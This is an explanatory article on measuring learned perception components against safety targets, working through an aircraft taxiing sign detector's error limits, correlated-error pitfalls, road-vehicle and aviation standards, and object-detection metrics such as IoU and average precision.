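# Measuring the outputs of machine-learning components against safety criteria: metrics, thresholds and remeasurement after change

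## What is measured when a learned component is assured

A learned component is a part of a larger system whose behaviour comes from training on examples instead of from rules written by a programmer. Examples include software that finds pedestrians in a car's camera images and software that sorts photographs of the retina into healthy and diseased. Such components get some inputs wrong that they did not meet in training, and more training does not entirely remove the problem. The US National Academies, in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), state that perception systems built this way "will never be perfect" and that designers have to plan for it. Mathematical proof does not yet scale to large neural networks, so engineers have to rely on testing, which includes estimating how often the component errs.

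Safety assurance means giving good grounds for confidence that a system's remaining risk is acceptable. For a learned component, much of the evidence comes from measurement. Engineers run the component on inputs with known correct answers, count the errors and compare the result with a limit. For the count to be meaningful, they must first decide which part of the system to test and which errors to count.

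### Model, component and system

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) uses the example of a sign detector in an emergency braking system for taxiing aircraft. A camera on the aircraft films the ground ahead, and when a No Entry sign comes into view, the system warns the crew that they are close to a restricted area.

The *model* is the trained neural network, which takes a single image and returns a detection or no detection. The *learned component* is the model together with its pre-processing and post-processing. Pre-processing turns the video signal into images like those the network was trained on. Post-processing takes twelve successive outputs and confirms a sign if at least six of them are detections. The *system* consists of the learned component, the camera, the controller that sends the alert, and the cockpit warning display. The pilots are supposed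 to spot the signs themselves, and the alert is there in case they are distracted.

Other writers draw these boundaries differently. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines the component as the model plus the hardware and software that run it. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) uses "ML system" for a grouping that includes even the training data. The labels matter little, but anyone comparing two error rates should check which parts the testers measured. One missed image in twelve is an error of the model but has no effect on the component.

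An error passes through the same boxes before it leads to a hazard. Suppose low sun washes out a sign. Missing the sign in one image has no effect, because the post-processing tolerates six misses in twelve. If the network misses it in seven, the component does not confirm the sign and the controller sends no alert. An attentive pilot would brake anyway, but a distracted one may roll into a taxiway against the traffic. Burton therefore uses the term "safety-related failure" only for a model error that the post-processing fails to compensate for, so that an unsafe action can follow.

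Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, set an equally narrow criterion for a car that must halt at stop signs. They set a limit of 0.002 on the probability that the model misses a stop sign and the component passes on the result without marking it as doubtful. A false report of a stop sign does not count against that limit. A missed sign that does count may still not lead to a hazard, because another source of information in the car may correct the error.

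Hawkins and colleagues state that a model's measurable features, such as its number of correct detections on a test set, do not include risk, so the safety analysis has to connect those features to harm.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

In a hypothetical test of the airport detector, testers run the network on 10,000 images, 1,000 of which show a No Entry sign, and sort the answers into a four-cell table called a confusion table.

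| | Network reports a sign | Network reports no sign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign present | 920 hits | 80 misses | 1,000 |
| No sign present | 180 false alarms | 8,820 correct rejections | 9,000 |

*Recall*, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of real signs that the network detects, here 920 out of 1,000, or 0.92. The miss rate is the remainder, 0.08. *Precision* is the share of the network's reports that are right, here 920 out of 1,100, or 0.84. The false alarm rate is the share of cases without a sign in which the network reports one, here 180 out of 9,000, or 0.02.

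Precision, unlike recall, depends on how common signs are. If only one image in a hundred shows a sign, the same network with the same hit and false-alarm rates produces about 92 hits and 198 false alarms in 10,000 images. Recall is still 0.92, but precision drops to 0.32. A precision figure is therefore of little use unless the mix of test images resembles the mix in use.

Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is more misleading. The network scores 0.974, but a broken detector that never reports anything would score 0.90 on the same images. One of the sample requirements in AMLAS is that a component shall identify the presence of any person in a defined area "with an accuracy of at least 0.93". If accuracy there means the share of all images judged correctly, a detector that never reports a person will pass whenever at most 7% of images contain one. Hawkins and colleagues do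 warn elsewhere in the guidance against relying on a single measure.

Only the first row of the table matters for a missing alert, and Pai restricts the analysis to scenes that contain a sign. This keeps the mathematics short but leaves out false alarms, and Pai concedes that the resulting requirements are more optimistic than they should be.

### Failure probability under an operational profile

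A miss rate of 0.08 describes one set of test images. Safety engineers want a figure for real use, and for that they need the operational profile, meaning how often each kind of input occurs once the system is in service. Pai defines the failure probability of a model as a sum over all possible inputs:

P(failure) = Σ 1(x) · P(x)

Here P(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, and 1(x) equals 1 if the model gets x wrong and 0 if it gets x right. The formula adds up the probabilities of all the inputs the model gets wrong, so an error on a scene that occurs daily counts far more than an error on one that almost never occurs.

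No one can list every possible image, but grouping them by condition shows how the sum behaves. The figures below, again invented, cover only images that contain a sign. The miss rates are for the same unaltered network at both airports.

| Condition | Miss rate | Share of images, airport A | Contribution | Share of images, airport B | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.0400 | 0.50 | 0.025 |
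| Rain | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.40 | 0.060 |
| Low sun | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.0175 | 0.10 | 0.035 |
| Failure probability | | | 0.080 | | 0.120 |

Pai's requirement for this detector is a miss probability of at most 0.1 per image. The network meets it at airport A but fails it at airport B, where it rains more. A failure probability depends on both the model and the profile, and quoting it without identifying both is a common way to mislead people, usually by accident.

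The definition also connects safety engineering with machine-learning research. Machine-learning researchers use the term generalisation error for the average penalty a model incurs on inputs drawn from the real distribution. Pai proves that if the penalty is one for each wrong answer and zero for each right answer, the generalisation error of a yes-or-no classifier equals its failure probability. The figure researchers already try to estimate is therefore the one safety engineers need, provided both assume the same distribution of inputs.

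Neither of them can compute it exactly. Burton points out that nobody can fully characterise the distribution of inputs for something as complex as automated driving, so every measured failure rate only approximates the rate on the road. The problem is worse for inputs from outside the operating domain (the conditions in which the system is meant to work), such as those a detector tested on German roads might receive in France. Kläs and colleagues see no reasonable way to test such inputs representatively, so they assume that the model fails on all of them.

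### The dispute over giving software a failure probability

Assigning a failure probability to software goes against long practice. In civil aviation, as Pai describes it, the severity of a possible failure determines a numerical limit on its probability, which engineers apply to hardware. It also determines a development assurance level, which sets how rigorously a team must specify, write, review and test its work. For software, the established guidelines deliberately avoid failure probabilities and use only the assurance level, relying on a process strict enough to find and correct mistakes.

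This makes sense because hardware wears out and programs do not. Two identical pumps break down at different times, but a manufacturer who watches enough pumps can state a failure rate. A mistake in a program is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever the triggering input arrives. Engineers call such failures systematic, as opposed to random, and the natural response is to remove the fault.

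The objection to failure rates for learned components is that a trained network that no longer learns in service is a fixed function. If it misses a sign in one image, it will miss the sign in an identical image every time. Nothing about this is random, so the concept of a "probability of failure" seems not to apply.

Pai and Kläs and colleagues give much the same answer: the randomness comes from the inputs. A printed railway timetable with one wrong departure never changes, but we can still measure the share of travellers it misleads, which depends on the trains they take. In the formula above, 1(x) is fixed once training ends, and all the randomness is in P(x). Kläs and colleagues add a practical argument. Standards such as IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, already set target failure rates for a whole safety function, but engineers apply them only to random faults.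 Systematic faults that remain undetected also cause failures and raise the actual failure rate. A learned component will very likely contain some of these faults, and good techniques exist for estimating how often inputs will trigger them.

The answer works as a definition, but it leaves a harder problem unsolved, because failures of a fixed function tend to come in runs. To get from images to signs, Pai treats the twelve answers as independent, while acknowledging that they are not, since successive images of one sign look much alike. Suppose a network has a miss rate of 0.08 because it misses the same 8 per cent of signs in every image. It satisfies the per-image limit of 0.1, but the component fails to confirm 8 signs in 100. With one sign per taxi operation, that is four hundred times the component's limit of 2 in 10,000 operations.

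Pai argues in defence that the coin-toss model serves only to set requirements, and that testers must verify all of them, including the limit on the component, with realistic sequences. This defence holds if the testers do so, but a team that checked only the per-image figure would have shown very little.

These writers all want to keep process rigour alongside numerical measurement. Pai expects regulators to require both for learned components. Kläs and colleagues build their safety argument in two branches. One shows that the component meets its numerical target, and the other shows that developers reduced the risk as far as was reasonably practicable.

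### What the standards ask for in numbers

An engineer who turns to the published documents for a figure will mostly find instructions for arriving at one.

For road vehicles, the base standard is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It deals with hazards that arise without any part being faulty, such as when a function fails to perceive its surroundings correctly. Developers must specify acceptance criteria for the remaining risk. Burton explains that these criteria are quantitative and that each safety goal also needs validation targets, which are values testers can check as evidence that the criteria are met. The 2022 edition is current, but ISO began a working-draft study for its revision on 3 July 2026.

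ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends that approach to AI. It has a clause on "Metrics, measurements and threshold design", another on the role of quantitative targets alongside qualitative arguments, and an annex of typical performance metrics. Its introduction explains that it doesn't set detailed requirements for what makes the remaining risk acceptable, because applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. Each project therefore has to argue that its own remaining risk is acceptable.

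The document is a Publicly Available Specification, a step short of a full standard, and ISO now lists it as due for revision. ISO had planned a second part on general requirements, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence — Part 2*, but abandoned the project on 16 March 2026. On 7 October it registered two projects for full International Standards under the number 8800: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements. A technical report titled *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* has been in preparation since June 2026.

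AMLAS is a method from the University of York, not a standard, and its first version dates from February 2021. It requires developers to write performance and robustness requirements for the model and tie them to the outputs that the safety assessment marked as safety-related. Its figures, such as the 0.93 above, are examples. The acceptable level of risk has to come from outside the method, either from the performance of an existing system, from standards, or from people who know the setting.

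The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published Issue 2 of its concept paper on AI in March 2024. Pai finds that the paper does not show how to derive performance requirements from a safety target, or which metrics and values would be sufficient. EASA published a proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025 and a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June 2026 (EASA, 2026). In the summary of its approach, the agency calls for evidence of "an appropriate level of performance", with a clear link to the safety assessment, but gives no figure.

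The aviation industry's own standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, has not been published yet. In August 2025, the two bodies writing it, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), were aiming for June 2026. The page for EUROCAE's working group, *WG-114*, still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The accompanying report on use cases should follow in mid-2027.

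### The order of the work

The developer therefore has to produce the number and defend it. The work starts with a safety target for the whole system, such as a tolerable rate of missing alerts per flight hour. Engineers derive a limit for the learned component from this target. They choose a metric that counts the errors the limit covers, and test the component on inputs that resemble real use. Finally, they decide whether the component meets the limit, allowing for sampling error.

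Later, a supplier replaces the camera, a team retrains the network, or the operator starts flying to airport B. Someone must then decide whether the old verdict still holds and how much to measure again. The order of the steps is not strict. Hawkins and colleagues expect teams to repeat them, because developers can go back to the training data, or to the requirement itself, after a failed test.

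## Deriving an error limit from a safety target

Pai's limit of 0.1 misses per image is calculated from a tolerable rate of failed alerts per flight hour for the whole aircraft. Engineers have to justify that rate, divide it among the parts of the system, and convert the learned component's share into a figure that testers can measure on images. The arithmetic is short, and most of the difficulty is in the assumptions. For example, assuming that a network's errors on successive images are independent can change the resulting limit several hundredfold.

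### Where a tolerable rate can come from

Hawkins and colleagues name three sources: standards, an existing system's record and the views of people who know the setting. Developers can also use the error rate of the people who do the job today.

In civil aviation, the tolerable rate of a failure depends on its severity. The Federal Aviation Administration's advisory circular *AC 23.1309-1E* (2011) gives the scale for small airplanes in the United States. The rates below are per flight hour, so 10⁻³ means once in a thousand hours.

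| Severity | Typical effect | Light single-engine airplanes | Commuter airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to an occupant | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁹ |

An engineer can look up the figure before starting a design, and competing products that can fail in the same way face the same limit. The weak point is where the figures come from. The FAA explains its limit on the rate of each catastrophic failure in light airplanes from the accident record, which showed about one fatal accident in restricted visibility per 10,000 flight hours. Failures of the airplane's own systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁵ per hour. The FAA then assumed that an airplane has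 about ten possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁶ per hour.

No such count supports the figure for minor effects. The circular says only that less severe failures can be more likely, and a note describes all the rates as orders of magnitude. The 10⁻³ used to derive the sign detector's limit is therefore a sensible convention, and giving the limit to three decimal places overstates its precision.

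The rate is also an average. The FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B*, the corresponding circular for large transport airplanes, defines it as the number of failures expected over the operating life of all airplanes of a type, divided by the total hours they fly. A fleet can therefore meet the limit even if the failure rate at one badly lit airport exceeds it.

The severity of a failure depends on how the aircraft uses the component's output. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) considers several uses for a network that reads airport signs. If the network only assists the pilot, its failures have minor effects, because the pilot keeps watching the ground and stays in control. If its output helps to steer an autonomous aircraft, the system may need development assurance level A or B, the two strictest. The same miss rate could therefore be acceptable for the first use and far too high for the second.

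The "minor" label on Pai's braking system also depends on the crew, who are expected to see the signs without the alert. Hawkins and colleagues warn about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automatic aid. If crews learn to wait for the alert, a missing alert is no longer a minor event, and 10⁻³ is the wrong starting point.

Comparing the new system with an existing one avoids the scale. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) cites a principle in French railway law that a new technical system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones. US regulators similarly require new medical devices to be substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The public already accepts the older system's risk, at least tacitly, and its failures are on record. But companies often turn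 to machine learning because no earlier technology could do the job, and then there is no such record. Where a record exists, it reflects the older system's operational profile, which may differ from the new one's, and it may also be poor. Hawkins and colleagues allow for a threshold above or below current performance, so someone still has to decide how far above or below.

Dong and colleagues think average human performance is the most promising yardstick for many systems with learned components. The European Union uses this yardstick in its approval rules for fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer must use an overall validation target to show that the automated system will not increase the risk to occupants and other road users compared with manually driven vehicles. It must also make this comparison for each safety-relevant scenario, so that a good record on motorways cannot offset a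 bad one at pedestrian crossings.

People find this comparison easy to understand, and it works where no earlier machine exists, but it does not settle what the target should be. Dong and colleagues cite studies of self-driving cars with targets ranging from as safe as a human driver to a hundred times safer. The average over all drivers is an undemanding standard because it includes drunk and exhausted drivers. The available figures also usually describe the whole task. Accident statistics record crashes, but a developer of a pedestrian detector would want to know how often drivers failed to see a pedestrian and nothing happened. The comparison is easier when experts and the component examine the same images. For cancer screening from X-rays, Hawkins and colleagues suggest setting the rates of correct and false positives based on what human experts achieve and how much checking will remain.

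That leaves the judgement of stakeholders, which according to Hawkins and colleagues may rest on scientific understanding, the legal and ethical framework, personal experience, or lessons from failures in similar systems. Judgement can be used when there are no statistics, and it can include the views of the people who would suffer the harm. It is poorly suited to choosing between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵, since hardly anyone has an intuition for the difference, and a second panel might well pick another number. It is better suited to deciding how bad a given failure would be, and the severity scale depends on it for that. The FAA wants numerical analysis to complement engineering and operational judgement, not replace it.

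### Dividing the rate among the parts

The developer of a sign detector can use a tolerable rate for the aircraft only once someone has worked out the detector's share of it. Dong and colleagues start with a hazard and operability study, in which specialists go through the system's intended behaviour with guide words such as "no", "too much" and "too little" and ask what each deviation would cause. They link causes to consequences through chains of intermediate events and turn the chains into a fault tree.

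A fault tree has an unwanted event at the top and the failures that could produce it at the bottom, connected by logic gates. Under an OR gate, any one failure is enough, and small probabilities approximately add. Under an AND gate, all the failures must occur together, and their probabilities multiply if they are independent. Engineers can calculate upwards from known component failure rates or downwards from a target. Calculating downwards has many solutions, because a tighter limit on one part allows a looser limit on another. Dong and colleagues therefore expect teams to try several allocations, see which are achievable, and retrain the model if necessary.

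The aircraft braking system has a single channel from camera to warning display. A failure anywhere in the channel makes the alert malfunction, so the failures combine through OR gates. The top event in Pai's tree is a malfunction of the alert, either a false alert or a missed one. It can result from the warning display, the controller, random hardware failures or the learned component. Pai follows recommended practice in leaving out logic errors in the conventional software, but departs from it by including inadequate performance by the learned component.

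Pai took the numbers from Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues' *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (2024). By Pai's account, they rated both the loss and the malfunction of the alert as minor, which gives an aircraft-level limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. They assume an average flight of four hours, so the limit per flight is 4 × 10⁻³. Their fault tree allots a tenth of this, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, to signs that the component misses. They also assume that an aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight, so the limit per sign is 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 2 missed signs in 10,000.

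Pai states the result per taxi operation, but dividing by the number of signs gives a limit per sign. The two are equal only if a taxi operation means one encounter with one sign, and the calculations below use that meaning. Reading 2 × 10⁻⁴ as the limit for a whole flight, which includes two signs, would make the requirement twice as strict as intended.

Pai corrects one part of the older tree, where Dmitriev and colleagues had treated a missing alert as a loss of the alert function. An alert can also fail to sound because the network did not recognise the sign, even though every device is on and working. This is a malfunction and belongs in a different branch. Pai kept the original budgets so that readers could compare the results, and notes that other budgets would change the final figures but not the method.

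Adding a second safeguard normally relaxes the limit on the first. Hawkins and colleagues say that redundancy from conventional components may reduce the burden on the learned component, and that the allocation should reflect human oversight. Both add AND gates, so the limit depends on whether the failures are independent. Suppose crews overlook one No Entry sign in 1,000 and the detector misses 2 in 10,000. If these failures are independent, both miss the same sign in 2 of every 10 million encounters. Now suppose all these failures occur in the 1 per cent of approaches with low sun, where crews overlook one sign in 10 and the detector misses one in 50. Even if the failures are independent within those approaches, both now miss the same sign in 2 of every 100,000 encounters overall, a hundred times as often, although neither overall miss rate has changed.

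Under the FAA's circular for transport airplanes, any set of failures counts as a single failure unless someone can show that they are independent. Designers are to assume that any single failure will happen, whatever its probability, and make sure that it is not catastrophic. So no measured miss rate, however low, would justify making a learned component the only barrier against a catastrophe in such an airplane.

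### From missed signs to missed images

The component's limit is now 2 missed signs in 10,000. The network processes one image at a time, so its developers want a limit they can check on single images. The conversion depends on how many images of each sign the network receives and how many correct detections the post-processing requires.

The number of chances the network has to detect a sign depends on the aircraft's movement. Pai lists the parameters without repeating the derivation, but the number can be worked out from them. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 metres per second, an aircraft covers 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking at 6 metres per second squared. The alert must therefore come at least 66 metres before the sign. The system has to detect signs from 85 metres, which leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds.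 At ten images a second, the network has twelve chances to detect the sign.

Since the post-processing needs six detections, in any order, the component misses the sign when the network misses it in seven images or more. Pai treats each image like the toss of a biased coin that comes up "miss" with probability p, regardless of the other tosses. The binomial formula then gives the probability that the component misses a sign:

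P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the twelve images are misses. There are 792 ways to get exactly seven misses. With p = 0.1, each has a probability of 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or 5.9 × 10⁻⁸, so together they have a probability of 4.68 × 10⁻⁵. The remaining terms are small.

| Misses in twelve images | Number of ways | Probability if p = 0.1 | Probability if p = 0.124 |
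|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 | 4.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.84 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 8 | 495 | 0.32 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.16 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 9 to 12 | 299 | 0.02 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Sign missed | | about 5 × 10⁻⁵ | about 2 × 10⁻⁴ |

The component just reaches its limit at about 0.124 misses per image. Pai makes 0.124 the maximum for the network's true error rate, which nobody can observe, and requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 in testing, or a recall of at least 0.9. The gap allows for differences between the test set and real use. On paper the margin is comfortable, because with a network at 0.1 the component would miss signs at only a quarter of its allowed rate. The table also shows that missed signs become four times as common when the miss rate per image rises by only about a quarter.

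Because the formula is so steep, strict targets look easy to meet. If the safety assessment had rated a missing alert as major, the tolerable rate would be a hundred times lower for all but the lightest class of small airplane. With the rest of the allocation unchanged, the component could miss only 2 signs in a million, yet the formula would still allow about 0.06 misses per image, half the earlier figure. A developer who trusted the formula would conclude that halving the network's errors was enough to meet a target a hundred times stricter. Nearly all of the extra safety would come from the assumption that the twelve errors are independent.

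Pai also uses the same model to derive a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for each sequence of twelve images. The calculation adds one standard deviation (1.04) to the expected number of misses at p = 0.1 (1.2) and divides the sum by twelve. The ratio is unsuitable as a pass mark for individual sequences because three misses in twelve exceed it, and by the binomial formula a network that exactly meets the limit of 0.1 will produce three or more in about 11 per cent of sequences. It would be worse as a limit on the average, because a network that missed 18.7 per cent of all images would leave the component missing about 26 signs in 10,000, thirteen times its limit.

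### The earlier limit of 0.19

Dmitriev and colleagues had derived a much looser limit for nearly the same system, allowing 0.19 misses per image and requiring five detections instead of six. Pai reports that they used the Poisson distribution, a model for counts of rare events, although they acknowledged that the binomial would be more precise. Pai criticises the justification as weak.

If the component requires five detections, it misses a sign when the network misses it in eight or more images. By the binomial formula, at 0.19 misses per image this happens for 4 signs in 10,000, twice the limit. The highest miss rate that satisfies the limit under this rule is about 0.17.

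Most of the gap between 0.19 and 0.124 therefore comes from the confirmation rule, and less from the choice of distribution. The next table compares three rules. Its last column shows how a lenient rule lets through more false alarms, assuming, as in the earlier hypothetical test, that the network raises a false alarm in 2 per cent of images without a sign.

| Detections needed out of 12 | Highest miss rate per image | Probability of confirming a sign that is not there, per twelve images |
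|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.172 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 0.124 | 5.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 7 | 0.083 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

Pai reads slightly higher values for the first and last rows from a chart, 0.177 and 0.087. With either value, the formula gives a result that exceeds the limit by a fifth or more, so it is worth calculating the values instead of reading them from the chart.

A network with a miss rate of 0.15 fails under the six-detection rule but passes under the five-detection rule. A per-image limit is therefore incomplete without its confirmation rule. Changing the rule later, perhaps to stop nuisance alerts, also changes the requirement on the network.

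### When the network misses the same sign again and again

All these figures assume that errors are independent, as is common in reliability work. Dong and colleagues, for example, note that the measure they use, the probability of misclassification per random input, is defined for independent successive inputs. That assumption is reasonable for photographs drawn at random from a large collection. It is less reasonable for twelve images taken during 1.2 seconds of taxiing, because the aircraft moves only about a metre and a half between images. If the sun is in the lens for the first image, it will probably still be there for the twelfth.

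For the network from the earlier example at airport A, with its average miss rate of 0.08, the binomial formula predicts about 1 missed sign in 100,000, far below the limit. But the weather does not change between one image and the next, so the formula has to be applied to each condition separately. The table assumes that the conditions are as common among signs as among images.

| Condition | Share of signs | Miss rate per image | Probability that the component misses a sign | Contribution |
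|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.0000005 | 0.0000004 |
| Rain | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.0007 | 0.0001 |
| Low sun | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.085 | 0.0042 |
| All signs | | | | 0.0043 |

The component misses 43 signs in 10,000, which is more than twenty times its limit. Low sun accounts for nearly all of these misses, although it affects only one sign in twenty. This calculation still underestimates the misses, because it treats the twelve images as independent once the weather is known. Some signs will also be dirty, faded or half hidden, and the network will tend to miss those in every image.

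If the network misses the same signs in every image, a miss rate of 0.1 means the component misses one sign in ten, which is 500 times its limit. Under the FAA's definition, the twelve misses of such a sign would count as one failure.

An even worse arrangement is possible. For a given miss rate, the component misses the most signs when the network misses exactly seven of the twelve images of some signs and none of the others. With an average of 1.2 misses per twelve images, the component could then miss 1.2/7, or 17 per cent, of signs. The same reasoning, known as Markov's inequality, gives a per-image limit that doesn't assume errors are independent. To guarantee at most 2 missed signs in 10,000 however the errors cluster, the miss rate must be no higher than 2 × 10⁻⁴ × 7/12, or about 0.00012. That is roughly a thousand times stricter than 0.124, and probably unachievable for an image classifier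 working outdoors.

Errors can also fall in a harmless pattern. A network that missed every second image of every sign would have a miss rate of 0.5, five times the limit, but the component would still confirm every sign, with exactly six detections each. When images depend on one another, meeting the per-image limit is neither sufficient nor necessary for meeting the per-sign limit.

Pai defends the binomial model on the grounds that it only sets requirements, which testers must then verify on realistic sequences. He adds that random behaviour lies between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, one that is consistently wrong. He concludes that a requirement derived from random behaviour represents the worst tolerable behaviour.

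This last argument proves less than it may seem to, because the network at airport A lies between the same extremes and meets the per-image requirement, yet fails the component's limit by a wide margin. In Pai's scheme, the requirement on missed signs is what protects the aircraft. That requirement is first on the list and does not depend on the binomial model.

Testers must therefore measure missed signs as well as missed images. In the per-sign test, each approach to a sign is one trial. The tester plays the recorded sequence through the complete component, including the post-processing, and notes whether it confirms the sign. A thousand approaches count as only a thousand trials, even though they yield 12,000 images. The approaches must also include low sun, rain and worn signs as often as they occur in service. Testing against a limit of 2 in 10,000 takes many thousands of separate approaches.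 Flight tests alone won't supply that many. According to the FAA's circular for small airplanes, the usual certification flight test is too small a sample for applying probability values.

The per-image figure is still useful because it is available after every training run and, when broken down by condition, shows developers where the missed signs come from. Suppose the developers at airport A reduce the miss rate in low sun from 0.35 to 0.15 and change nothing else. The average per image falls only from 0.08 to 0.07, but missed signs fall from 43 in 10,000 to between 1 and 2 in 10,000. This is within the limit, provided that errors within each condition are independent, which developers can check only with the per-sign test.

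### False alarms, damaged images and changing surroundings

Pai's derivation leaves out false alarms, although the safety assessment gives a false alert the same severity as a missing one. This omission favours a rule that requires fewer detections to confirm an alert. At ten images a second, ten minutes of taxiing contain 500 sets of twelve images. With 2 per cent false alarms per image, the five-detection rule would produce a false alert about once in 900 such periods and the six-detection rule about once in 37,000. Both figures again assume that errors in different images are independent, but an advertising board that resembles a No Entry sign would cause false detections in image after image, every time an aircraft passed it.

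False alerts also affect the top of the calculation, because a crew that has heard several may stop reacting to real ones, which then no longer prevent anything. A complete derivation would set limits on both errors together. As a first step, Pai proposes replacing the binomial model with a multinomial one, which allows more outcomes per image than hit and miss.

The derivation also assumes that the camera is working, calibrated and firmly mounted, and that the images reach the network undamaged. Machine-learning researchers usually study robustness, meaning performance on blurred, noisy or otherwise disturbed inputs, separately from ordinary accuracy. Pai argues that safety engineers should not separate them. If insects on the lens are a normal part of taxiing in summer, images with insects on them belong in the description of the operating domain, and misses caused by them count like any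 others. He suggests dividing the ceiling of 0.124 between disturbed inputs and the rest. If disturbances caused misses in 0.03 of all images, for example, 0.094 would remain for everything else. He does not say how to measure the first part, which would require knowing how often each disturbance occurs in service.

Finally, the calculation treats the miss rate as constant. Pai acknowledges that it may drift as the inputs change, and says engineers must consider how long they expect the mix of inputs to stay stable. This is hard to reconcile with the aviation target, which averages over the operating life of an aircraft type. In that time, airports repaint their signs and change their lighting many times, and operators change their routes. If the operator in the example moves from airport A to the rainier airport B, where low sun is also twice as common, missed signs rise from 43 to 87 in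 10,000 with the same network and software.

The component's limit also depends on the number of signs per flight, assumed to be two. At a larger airport with six, the same allotment of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight leaves less than 0.7 × 10⁻⁴ for each sign. By the binomial formula, a network with a miss rate of 0.1 per image would still comply, at 0.5 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, but one at the ceiling of 0.124 would have three times the permitted rate.

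## Choosing a metric that counts dangerous errors

In the taxiing example, the network gives a yes-or-no answer for each image, so its errors are easy to count. Most detectors in road vehicles output a box, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each object they find. A tester must decide how closely a box has to fit the object to count as a hit, and what to do with low-scoring boxes. The standard tools for this are intersection over union and average precision. They work well for ranking detectors in research competitions, but a component can meet a requirement based on them and still be too dangerous to use.

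### From box overlap to average precision

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area that the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 if the boxes do not overlap. Suppose a stop sign fills a square of 40 by 40 pixels and the detector draws a box of the right size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 40 = 1,200 pixels and together cover 2,000, so the IoU is 0.6. *A Comparative Analysis of Object Detection Metrics with a Companion Open-Source Toolkit* (Padilla, Passos and colleagues, 2021) gives 0.5 and 0.75 as the most common thresholds. The box counts as a hit at 0.5, but at 0.75 it counts as two errors, a false alarm for the box and a miss for the sign.

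The same displacement lowers IoU more for a small object than for a large one. A shift of 4 pixels leaves the 40-pixel sign with an IoU of 0.82 but a 10-pixel sign with only 0.43. Some testers therefore use other rules, but these have weaknesses too. One rule accepts any box that contains the object's centre, but *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) points out that a detector can satisfy it by drawing very large boxes.

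Average precision takes the scores into account. In an example from Padilla and colleagues, a detector draws 12 boxes on a set of images containing 12 cats. The tester accepts the boxes one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and calculates precision and recall after each. The first eight boxes are all hits.

| Boxes accepted | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
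| 8 | 8 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 10 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| 12 | 11 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. To smooth the curve, the tester first replaces each precision with the highest value at that recall or any higher recall. Precision is then 1 up to a recall of 0.667, and 0.917 for recalls between 0.667 and 0.917. The area is 0.667 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.917, or 0.896. The twelfth cat adds nothing to the area because the detector never finds it. *Mean* average precision (mAP) is the mean of average precision over all object classes, though some authors use the name for an average over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

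These conventions affect the result. Sampling the curve at 101 evenly spaced recall values gives an average precision of 0.890 for the cats, and sampling it at 11 gives 0.886. The IoU threshold matters much more. Three of the eleven hits have an IoU between 0.70 and 0.74, so raising the threshold to 0.75 turns them into errors and lowers the average precision to 0.51, even though the boxes are the same.

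### What average precision hides

*One Metric to Measure them All* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2020) shows that detectors with very different faults can have the same average precision. A detector that finds every object, but is wrong in half of its reports at every confidence score, has an average precision of 0.5. So does a detector that never raises a false alarm but finds only half of the objects. In a car, the first would cause needless braking and the second would cause collisions.

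Average precision also doesn't describe the component as installed, because it covers all possible score cut-offs, while an installed detector has one and discards every box below it. Accepting more low-scoring boxes can raise average precision but never lower it, however many of them are wrong. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) therefore treats it as a way to compare algorithms that gives relatively little information about the absolute performance of one configuration.

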